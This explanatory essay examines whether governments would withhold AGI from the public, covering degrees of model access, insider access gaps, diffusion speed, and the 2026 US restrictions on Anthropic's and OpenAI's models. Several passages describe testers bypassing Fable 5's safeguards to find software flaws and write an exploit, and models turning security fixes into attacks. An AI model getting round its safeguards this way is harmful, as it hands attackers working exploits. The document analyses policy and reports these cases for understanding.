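# Would governments restrict the public release of AGI, and does gradual or sudden diffusion matter?

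## What counts as releasing an AI system and how it then spreads

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as capable people. A company that has built AGI could keep it for its own staff, open it to a chosen list of outsiders, sell access to anyone, or publish it for anyone to copy. A government could leave that choice to the company or make the choice itself. Would governments keep the most capable systems from the general public, and does it matter whether the public gets powerful AI in small steps or all at once? Both answers depend on what "release" means, and people use the word for several different acts.

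There is no agreed threshold for AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. It also describes a 2023 dispute that arose when a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time). The two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Companies also define AGI differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Google DeepMind's, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that only equalled humans would meet Google DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's.

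*A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a measurable standard for AGI, which is to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models in ten domains, such as reasoning and memory. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%, with long-term memory a serious weakness. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, speculated that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. Her reason was that Anthropic's model, Claude, codes about as well as the company's top engineers.

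Decisions about access to a model can be made without an agreed threshold for AGI. In April 2026, Anthropic kept a model from general sale largely because it was so good at breaking into software, without anyone first having to decide whether it was AGI.

### Four degrees of access

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, while everyone else has to send requests to someone who is running it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. Four levels are enough to assess what a government can still undo: internal use, trusted access, general release and open weights.

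Internal use means that only the company that built the model uses it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, stress that such a system is already at work. Employees often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may let the system read the company's code or launch training runs. Unless someone has stolen the weights, a government can in principle still stop internal use, because every copy is on servers that the company controls. Finding out about it is harder, because internal use doesn't generate the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that a product on sale does. Officials therefore know mostly what the company chooses to tell them. An order to stop also can't undo work that the system has already done, for instance on the design of its successor.

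Under trusted access, the company or a government approves particular outsiders, who use the model over a network while the weights normally stay where they were. Shevlane called this kind of arrangement "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the developer provides capabilities through a controlled interface and can therefore enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. A government can order the company to close an account. The control is slightly imperfect because approved users can share a screen or a password, as Solaiman pointed out. Users also keep whatever the model produced before their account was closed, such as a list of flaws in a widely used program.

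General release gives access, through a product or a programming interface, to anyone who accepts the terms and pays. The company still runs the model on its own or rented servers, so it can withdraw the model from everybody, slow down heavy users or restrict what it will answer. That is why the US government could have new models withdrawn in 2026 after the public had started using them. Withdrawal is more disruptive at this stage because customers have built products on the model. Rivals may also have used its answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation.

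A government can do very little to undo an open-weight release. Once a company has published the trained parameters, anyone with the hardware can run, copy and alter them. Solaiman observed that downloaded models are hard to track and that users can easily weaken or disable their safety controls. Weights can also become public by accident. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by hosting the model itself, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later. The cost of hardware slows the spread of the largest models, but not for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. Once weights are public, a government can only restrict the companies that host such models and restrict the next model.

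A developer can release one model to different degrees at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with two configurations of a new model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Fable 5 routes risky requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This gave the public the model without all of its abilities, which shows that a restriction can apply to a single ability as well as to a whole system.

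### How a limit on release differs from other policies

A limit on release, unlike a halt to development, lets a laboratory keep training models, and people inside the companies debate the two policies separately. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described one debate over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use and another over whether to train new models at all. Keeping a model inside the company protects against misuse by outsiders, but it does much less against a model that its own developers cannot control, as an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

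Nationalising a laboratory changes who owns it but does not determine who can use its model, since a state or private laboratory could either sell the model to everyone or keep it for internal use. Stix and colleagues say that companies might merge with government projects or come under softer state control, and they expect that many of their concerns about internal use would still apply.

Rules on particular uses govern what people do with an AI system once they have access to it. For example, a law could require a doctor to sign every prescription the system writes, but the system would still be on sale to everybody. The distinction between restricting use and restricting access is less clear when the company builds the rule into the product, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

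### Five dates and the access gap

Five dates mark how a powerful AI capability reaches the world. The laboratory date is when the capability first exists inside a company. The trusted-access date is when selected outsiders get it, and the public date is when everyone else does. Wide productive use comes later, when ordinary firms and people use it to get work done. The rival date is when a competitor, another state or an open-weight developer matches the capability, which can happen at any point after the laboratory date.

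Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from public release in April 2026, is a useful example of staged access because the company published the early dates. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before an early version went into internal use on 24 February. On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to partners who maintain important software infrastructure, for cybersecurity work only. The public got access on 9 June to Fable 5, a newer model of the same class. Staff therefore had this class of model six weeks before the partners and fifteen weeks before the public. The June release did not let the public use it to write attacks on software, because Fable 5 passes such requests to a weaker model.

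The date when a rival caught up is harder to establish. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and some commentators thought it matched Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traced part of the disagreement to the existence of two versions of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 came very close to the early internal checkpoint, but the version that partners received in April was much better at turning a known flaw into a working attack. Earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. A rival can therefore match one skill and lag in another, so whether it has caught up depends on the version and the measure used for comparison.

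Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months between January and May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. For cyber skills alone, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months that summer, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Outsiders can score only models they can access or whose results the developer publishes, so open-weight models are probably further behind the models that laboratories keep secret.

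How much any restriction accomplishes depends on when comparable rival models become available. Tanabe (2026), in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, builds three scenarios from two variables, when models matching the frontier become widespread and how strictly access is controlled. The scenarios are a controlled system that works, an unstable two-tier system, and one in which practically everyone has access to frontier-level AI. Tanabe placed the world of June 2026 in the controlled scenario but did not treat it as permanent.

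The access gap is the lead that insiders have over the public. Measured in time, it is the delay between a laboratory developing a capability and the public getting access to it. Measured in capability, it is the difference on a given day between the best model insiders can use and the best model the public can use. There is a gap even when both use the same weights if staff run a version without safeguards.

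Such gaps are not new. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and finished its speech system Voice Engine more than a year before making it public. Acharya and Delaney write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that in the weeks after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI also had a model that could win gold at the world's leading mathematics competition and intended to keep it back for months. By November 2026, Mills's sources were describing unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones. Anonymous testimony from inside a company is hard to check, but public evidence supports part of it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

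### What can be gradual and what can be sudden

People who call the arrival of AGI gradual or sudden may mean the growth of capability in the laboratory, the release, or the spread into actual use, which economists call diffusion. These can happen at different speeds. Mythos Preview was a jump in capability, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber skills by Epoch AI's estimate (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), but Anthropic released it in stages. A long government restriction would produce the opposite combination, steady growth in capability followed by an abrupt release.

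Two invented timelines show the difference between gradual and sudden release. In both, a laboratory finishes a new model every January, and each scores 10 points more than the last on some scale of ability. In July 2030 the public is using the laboratory's newest model, which scores 100. In the first timeline, the laboratory releases each new model six months after finishing it. In the second, a government forbids new releases from July 2030 until July 2035, then lets the laboratory release its newest model.

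| July of | Best model in the laboratory | Public's best model with yearly releases | Public's best model with five years of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2031 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 2032 | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| 2033 | 130 | 130 | 100 |
| 2034 | 140 | 140 | 100 |
| 2035 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The laboratory progresses equally smoothly in both cases, and both publics end with the same model in the same month. With yearly releases, the access gap is 10 points for half of each year and zero for the other half, so the public never faces an increase of more than 10 points at once. Under withholding, the gap widens every January until it reaches 50 points in 2035, and the public then faces the full 50-point increase at once, having waited four and a half years for the abilities of the January 2031 model.

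That last feature is an assumption that may be wrong in either direction. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares two pictures of AI progress. In the scenario *AI 2027*, researchers develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in relative isolation inside a laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, progress comes from feedback between research and real-world use. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, five years without outside users would slow the laboratory down, and the model of July 2035 would score below 150. But Stix and colleagues argue that a company using its best systems to automate its own research could speed up without the public seeing it, in which case the final step would exceed 50 points.

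Releasing an AI system does not by itself bring it into use. Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion, and a review on Jotwell, an online law journal, illustrates the distinction with legal research. Creating a new language model is invention, building a better research tool on it is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Each stage has its own timescale. In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan notes a "big gap between models and products" and warns that tests of a model do not show whether products built on it are useful. For a technology to diffuse fully, organisations have to change their procedures and structures as well as buy it, and sometimes laws and norms have to change too. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, published an essay supporting Narayanan and Kapoor's view that economic, social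 and infrastructure factors set the pace of adoption.

Suppose a typical firm needs three years from first access to use a new capability routinely. With yearly releases, firms routinely use the 2031 model by July 2034. Under withholding, they routinely use nothing better than the 2030 model until July 2038, because they cannot test, buy or reorganise around a system before its release. Adoption is therefore gradual even though the release is sudden. Three years may be too long for the withheld model, since a much more capable system might need less adaptation by its users, and some critics of withholding expect the stored-up capability, or overhang, to take effect very quickly after release.

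Adoption is slow partly because organisations have to rewrite procedures and persuade staff, which an attacker working alone doesn't have to do. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each. After a sudden release, uses like this could spread within weeks, while hospitals, banks and law firms were still deciding what to buy.

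## The argument that governments would hold back the most capable AI

Fear of attacks like these is one reason why some forecasters expect governments to keep the most capable AI from the public. Another is that a government may want something its rivals don't have. The argument predicts what governments will do, whether or not they should, and it has five premises:

1. Governments will come to see AGI as decisive for national security.
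2. They will judge general release too dangerous, or too generous to rivals.
3. They will have the means to stop it.
4. They will value stopping it above the lost revenue, growth and public goodwill.
5. They will act in time.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). The 80% is an invented figure, used here to show how five plausible premises can produce an improbable forecast.

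If a premise fails, the public may still not get AGI, because the company that built it may prefer to keep it. A withheld model is therefore evidence for the argument only when the company wanted to release it and a government stopped it. Anthropic's own decision to hold back Mythos Preview in April 2026 fails that test. The US restriction on Fable 5 two months later passes it, since Anthropic had already judged the model ready for release, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

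### Would governments want to restrict AGI?

The argument that AGI would be decisive rests on its possible military effects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *Situational Awareness* (2024), chapter *IV. The Project*, that superintelligence will probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s and that a lead of months could decide a war. Some official bodies have reached similar conclusions. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

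Agencies' actions are better evidence than commissions' recommendations. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that by April the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the same department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview anyway.

However, AI is a general-purpose technology, and officials may judge it one use at a time. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects comparisons with the atomic bomb because the same chips are used for video games, logistics and medical imaging. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) warns that decision-makers can treat AI as a war-winning weapon in one field while dismissing it in another. A government that thought this way might restrict a model's hacking abilities but allow its other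 abilities to be sold.

A government that regards AI as decisive could also conclude that it should spread as widely as possible. China's "AI Plus" policy suggests this view. The Cairo Review describes the policy as deploying AI broadly across industry, services and science, rather than confining it to a state weapons programme.

AI laboratories have themselves made much of the case that release is dangerous. The Cairo Review argues that by withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic conceded the main premise of state control, that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Another concern is that release would help rivals. Aschenbrenner argues that if American laboratories published everything, China's government would get superintelligence free and could then build more hardware to run it on.

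That reasoning is much stronger against releasing open weights than against selling access to a model on the company's own servers. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), outside testers retrain a model called Agent-3-mini and find that it could then guide amateurs through making a biological weapon. The government thinks terrorists might destroy civilisation if they got the weights. But the model stays on public sale because it runs on the company's servers and its safeguards are hard to get round.

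Safeguards on hosted models can fail. In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 because it believed it had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Whether danger justifies withholding a hosted model therefore depends on how often its safeguards fail and how much harm one failure can do.

### Could they stop a release, and would they do it in time?

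Whatever their legal powers, officials may be able to hold back a model without a formal order. In March 2025 Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), imagined two officials visiting each leading lab, asking to follow its progress and saying they hope the matter won't become official. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, and the company complied. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reports that officials were approving access customer by customer. The Commerce Department had just used an export-control order against Anthropic, so OpenAI knew that it might face similar action if it refused.

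Washington has much less influence over foreign developers. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades Aschenbrenner's predictions, argues that because open models lag by only months, locking down American models would delay rivals' access to the capability but not prevent it. By contrast, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that no other country is close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider. Both may be right, because the American lead in hardware matters for serving millions of customers, while an attacker needs only one good copy of a slightly older model.

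Governments can accept very large costs when they feel threatened. Aschenbrenner points to March 2020, when the United States shut down over Covid within weeks and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The Trump administration also restricted two of the country's leading AI companies in June 2026, despite having promised a light touch. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected publicly. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he recalls that Trump had declared a year earlier that America would win the AI race by being pro-innovation, and warns, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril."

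The cost of a restriction also depends on how long it lasts. A delay of a few weeks postpones sales, but a ban of several years would take away the revenue that companies use to train their next models, and taxpayers would have to replace it if the government wanted the work to continue. Aschenbrenner accepts this and expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars. OpenAI, however, hoped to make GPT-5.6 widely available within weeks. Its case is evidence that a government will accept the cost of a short delay, which is far too weak to support the argument if the restriction is meant to last.

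Herd expects steady progress to give officials more and more evidence before AGI arrives, and national-security analysts to notice before politicians do. Aschenbrenner thinks the government will act but will be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as it was with the atomic bomb. The Institute for Security and Technology found the conversation about AI "breathless in industry, ponderous in government". The government restricted Fable 5 when customers were already using it, and the research firm Gartner said no government had blocked an AI model at that stage before.

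Acting late matters less for a hosted model, which a company can still switch off, than for weights that someone has already published or stolen. Aschenbrenner wants the government to step in years before superintelligence exists, partly because he fears theft.

### Preventing misuse and keeping an advantage

A government may restrict a model to prevent misuse or to keep an advantage over other countries, and officials often have both motives. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could aid national security, or harm it in the wrong hands. But fear of misuse is a reason to restrict a model only until safeguards improve, while the wish for an advantage is a reason to reserve it for the state and its partners for as long as that helps them.

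| Question | Preventing misuse | Keeping an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Which abilities does the government restrict? | Those that let a user do serious harm | Any that add to national power |
| Who has access in the meantime? | Anyone who can use the model safely, including foreigners who defend software | The state and its partners |
| When does the restriction end? | When safeguards work, or when defenders have fixed the weaknesses | When rivals catch up, or the state has something better |
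| What if a rival state secretly matches the model? | The restriction stays, because criminals still lack the ability | The restriction loses much of its purpose |

The White House's objection to wider access for Mythos Preview in spring 2026 has elements of both. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials cited security and computing capacity when Anthropic wanted to raise the number of organisations with access to about 120. The security concern fits the misuse motive, since each extra user increases the chance of a leak. The capacity concern is harder to explain by misuse. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, and the NSA was already a user. Officials may have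 wanted to protect the government's own supply, though hospitals and banks also depended on the software that other users were repairing. Anthropic denied a shortage, telling Axios in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint".

The limits on GPT-5.6 look more like temporary gating, but a dispute with Britain three months later looks less like it. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, "because they're American companies". A government worried only about misuse would have little reason to make a friendly tester wait. Still, insisting on the first review is much less restrictive than keeping the models out of Britain.

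A restriction that starts as a safety measure can also become useful to the state. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the NSA was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency doing this benefits when its targets lack the model, because with it they could find and repair those weaknesses first. The agency would therefore have a reason to oppose general release even after safeguards improved.

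### Four forecasts and what has happened since

Aschenbrenner made the boldest forecast in June 2024. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, after a frightening demonstration of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily and work for the state much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would work at a secure site. He expected the public to still have AI, because open models would continue to appear a couple of years behind the frontier and companies would sell civilian products once the initial danger had passed.

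In *Soft Nationalization* (August 2024), Cheng and Katzke called a new Manhattan Project unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding. They expected the government to tighten its control in steps as security worries grew, and to take ownership only as a last resort. The steps affecting customers range from requiring companies to disclose their major clients, to identity checks and approval of individual contracts, to having a state agency distribute the technology itself. Even in their most drastic scenario, set in 2035, the government buys only one company, a biotechnology firm whose AI makes it easy to design targeted viruses.

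Herd forecast in March 2025 that governments will probably pursue AGI and try to stop others from having it, though the timing is uncertain. Herd also raised the possibility that the United States and China would jointly limit the spread of AGI and promise to share the wealth from its inventions. The public would then get new medicines and machines without access to the system that designed them.

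In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain itself decides to keep its model Agent-2 internal in January 2027. It cites the dangers, but also wants to concentrate on its own research. The President declines to nationalise the company after advisers warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". In July OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public, which is cheaper and weaker than the internal model. Government representatives join an oversight committee only in October, after a whistleblower goes to the press.

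Events up to late 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke best. The customer-by-customer approvals for GPT-5.6 closely resemble one of the steps they listed. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, writes that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, describes the result as de facto licensing, meaning that companies need approval in practice although no law requires it. The AI companies remain privately owned.

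*AI 2027* got some striking details right. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, written in April 2026, points out that Mythos Preview became a capable hacker as a side effect of learning to code, as Agent-1 does in the scenario, and that Anthropic then withheld it. FutureSearch helped produce the scenario's timeline forecasts, and the update's writer admits that there is no way to measure how many details came true. In the scenario, the President supports OpenBrain, the company that builds Agent-1, but in reality the Pentagon was in open conflict with Anthropic.

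The government project that Aschenbrenner predicted has not appeared, but his deadline has not passed, and the two-year scorecard grades that prediction "Open". It grades his prediction that open-source models would fade as "Wrong". His prediction that the security services would be heavily involved has held up much better than his prediction of a single project. No government is known to have kept a finished model from the public for years against its maker's wishes, so long-term withholding remains untested.

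### Why the forecast could be wrong

Competition with China can push a government towards release. According to the Cairo Review, each time Washington delays or withdraws a model, foreign governments and companies have more reason to build on Chinese open-weight models, which no American official can switch off. A government that measures the race by how many people use its country's AI loses ground with every restriction. Commercial pressure also favours release, since AI companies need customers to pay for their data centres.

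Officials could also find out about a model too late. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outsiders, so the British learn nothing about the models it uses internally. The US order of June 2026 has a similar weakness. It asks companies to share models for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* in Scientific American. That period depends on a launch date, which a company that plans no release doesn't have.

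Companies may withhold systems for their own reasons, such as fear that rivals will use a model's answers to copy it. Chips used to serve customers are also unavailable for research, and a company whose best model speeds up its own research may gain more by keeping the model than by selling it. Governments would then be among the outsiders asking for access, as several US agencies were with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The public would still lack the most capable AI, but the argument would be wrong about the cause, and changing government policy would not give the public access.

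### A system that is safe to use but strategically valuable

Suppose a company builds a system that designs new materials and machines far faster than engineers can, and testers find no way for a customer to do serious harm with it. Manufacturers would use it to design better batteries and engines, and so would any armed forces that had it. A government that only wants to prevent misuse would have no reason to restrict this system, so the argument that governments would hold it back depends entirely on their wish to keep an advantage.

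Splitting the system into a public version and a restricted one, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, would not help much, because the armed forces and manufacturers want the same ability. Boeing, in Aschenbrenner's example, has separate products for the two markets and sells airliners freely but stealth fighters only to the government. The government could allow AI sales at home and forbid them abroad, but foreign users can work through domestic accounts. A rule about foreigners can also end domestic customers' access, as happened when the export-control order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its models completely.

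Whether it is worthwhile for a government to keep the most capable AI for itself depends on what a short lead can achieve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated in January 2026 that China was roughly six months behind the United States in frontier AI. A new military aircraft takes many years to develop and bring into service, so at that pace a six-month lead would bring little military benefit, and domestic industry would lose half a year of use. Aschenbrenner expects a century of technological progress in a few years. If that meant five years, six months would bring as much progress as a decade at the ordinary rate, and a government that believed this might well keep even a harmless system for itself. The US interventions of 2026 do not show whether a government would do so, because they concerned models that officials feared could be used for hacking.

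## How the United States restricted new models in 2026

Donald Trump began his second term by rescinding his predecessor's requirements for AI companies, and for more than a year his administration argued that new ones would slow innovation. Mythos Preview's hacking ability changed the policy within weeks. By 5 May 2026, the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department had just signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

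### The abandoned draft

Officials considered going much further than testing. Tom's Hardware reported that an early, unsigned draft of an executive order would have required review before release. In May, Politico reported that companies might need a government "green light" before releasing advanced models. The Miami Herald later compared that report with the order Trump signed.

The administration was divided over how far to restrict new models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarised anonymous White House accounts of three factions. David Sacks favoured innovation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily let the government see new models first.

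Trump shelved the draft in the second half of May, then signed a scaled-back version on 2 June. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that senior aides persuaded him that the administration couldn't put off a framework indefinitely. The review period fell from 90 days to 30, and little else of substance changed. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the shorter period as the AI industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight. The administration used a much stronger power ten days after signing the order, although giving up the 90-day review under industry pressure makes it look unlikely to withhold AGI for years.

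### How the review is meant to work

Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review process. It has four steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities and choose the threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials.
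2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who will get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners. Many press reports, including WIRED's, describe them as ending with public release, but the order sets no timetable for that. For example, a company that plans to give partners a new model on 1 July could show it to the government from 1 June. Under the order, it could then release the model to the public on 2 July or a year later.

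The order gives officials no power to refuse a release and does not describe what a model must do to pass. It also rules out reading the process as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The threshold is based only on cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that could design new weapons but was poor at hacking.

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, identifies further gaps in the order. Major developers could decline to take part, 30 days could be too short to find the risks, and the order relies on existing budgets.

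The administration also wanted some users to have more access to these models, so from the start its policy was partly about who should get a powerful model first. The order instructs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate. Three days later, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own professionals.

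### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and well before agencies had set up the review. Axios noted at the launch that in April the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for general release of such a model. By June it believed it had built sufficient safeguards, which the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the launch.

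At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for any export of the two models and for any transfer to a foreign national inside the United States. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the restriction covered its own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone.

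Officials gave several reasons. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could bypass the safeguards. The official thought the models should stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security systems. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a more alarming version of the bypass, in which Amazon and five other testers unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

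These reasons suggest different end dates for the restrictions. Anthropic could repair a safeguard in days or weeks, and strengthening government systems might take a little longer, but foreign intelligence services will always be interested in a powerful model. The letter also targeted foreigners, although a bypass would be just as useful to an American criminal. That focus may reflect the law Lutnick used more than what officials feared, since export controls regulate foreign access.

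Officials and Anthropic also disagree about what happened before the letter. The official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Both accounts can be true if officials approved the launch and changed their minds after seeing Amazon's findings. In that case, the government compelled Anthropic only after a request had failed.

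Anthropic's first objection was that the bypass was minor. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that made it identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

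Anthropic's second objection was to the standard the government had applied. The company distinguishes a narrow bypass, which unlocks one kind of behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. No tester had found a universal bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently prevent every narrow bypass, so a policy of recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to every laboratory. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

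Anthropic was judging its own product, but many outside experts agreed with its assessment. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

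Amazon, however, is a major backer of Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The published technical evidence supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous the bypass was. It is harder to judge whether officials acted reasonably on 12 June, because they had to decide before anyone had finished the comparison with other models.

### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline for five more days. Officials may have allowed the more dangerous version back first because they trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted safeguards to control millions of unknown users.

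Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. By Anthropic's own measurements, it blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found, but it would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This finding is awkward for the department, which issued its order while the old safeguards were in place.

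Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the conditions in Lutnick's letter:

- Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm.
- It would cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

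Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic publicly promised that when a new model advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give government testers the model and its safeguards before broad release. It also promised the testers staff and computing power. The executive order four weeks earlier had made such early access voluntary, but Anthropic now had a strong reason to provide it, particularly since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would worry about another shutdown.

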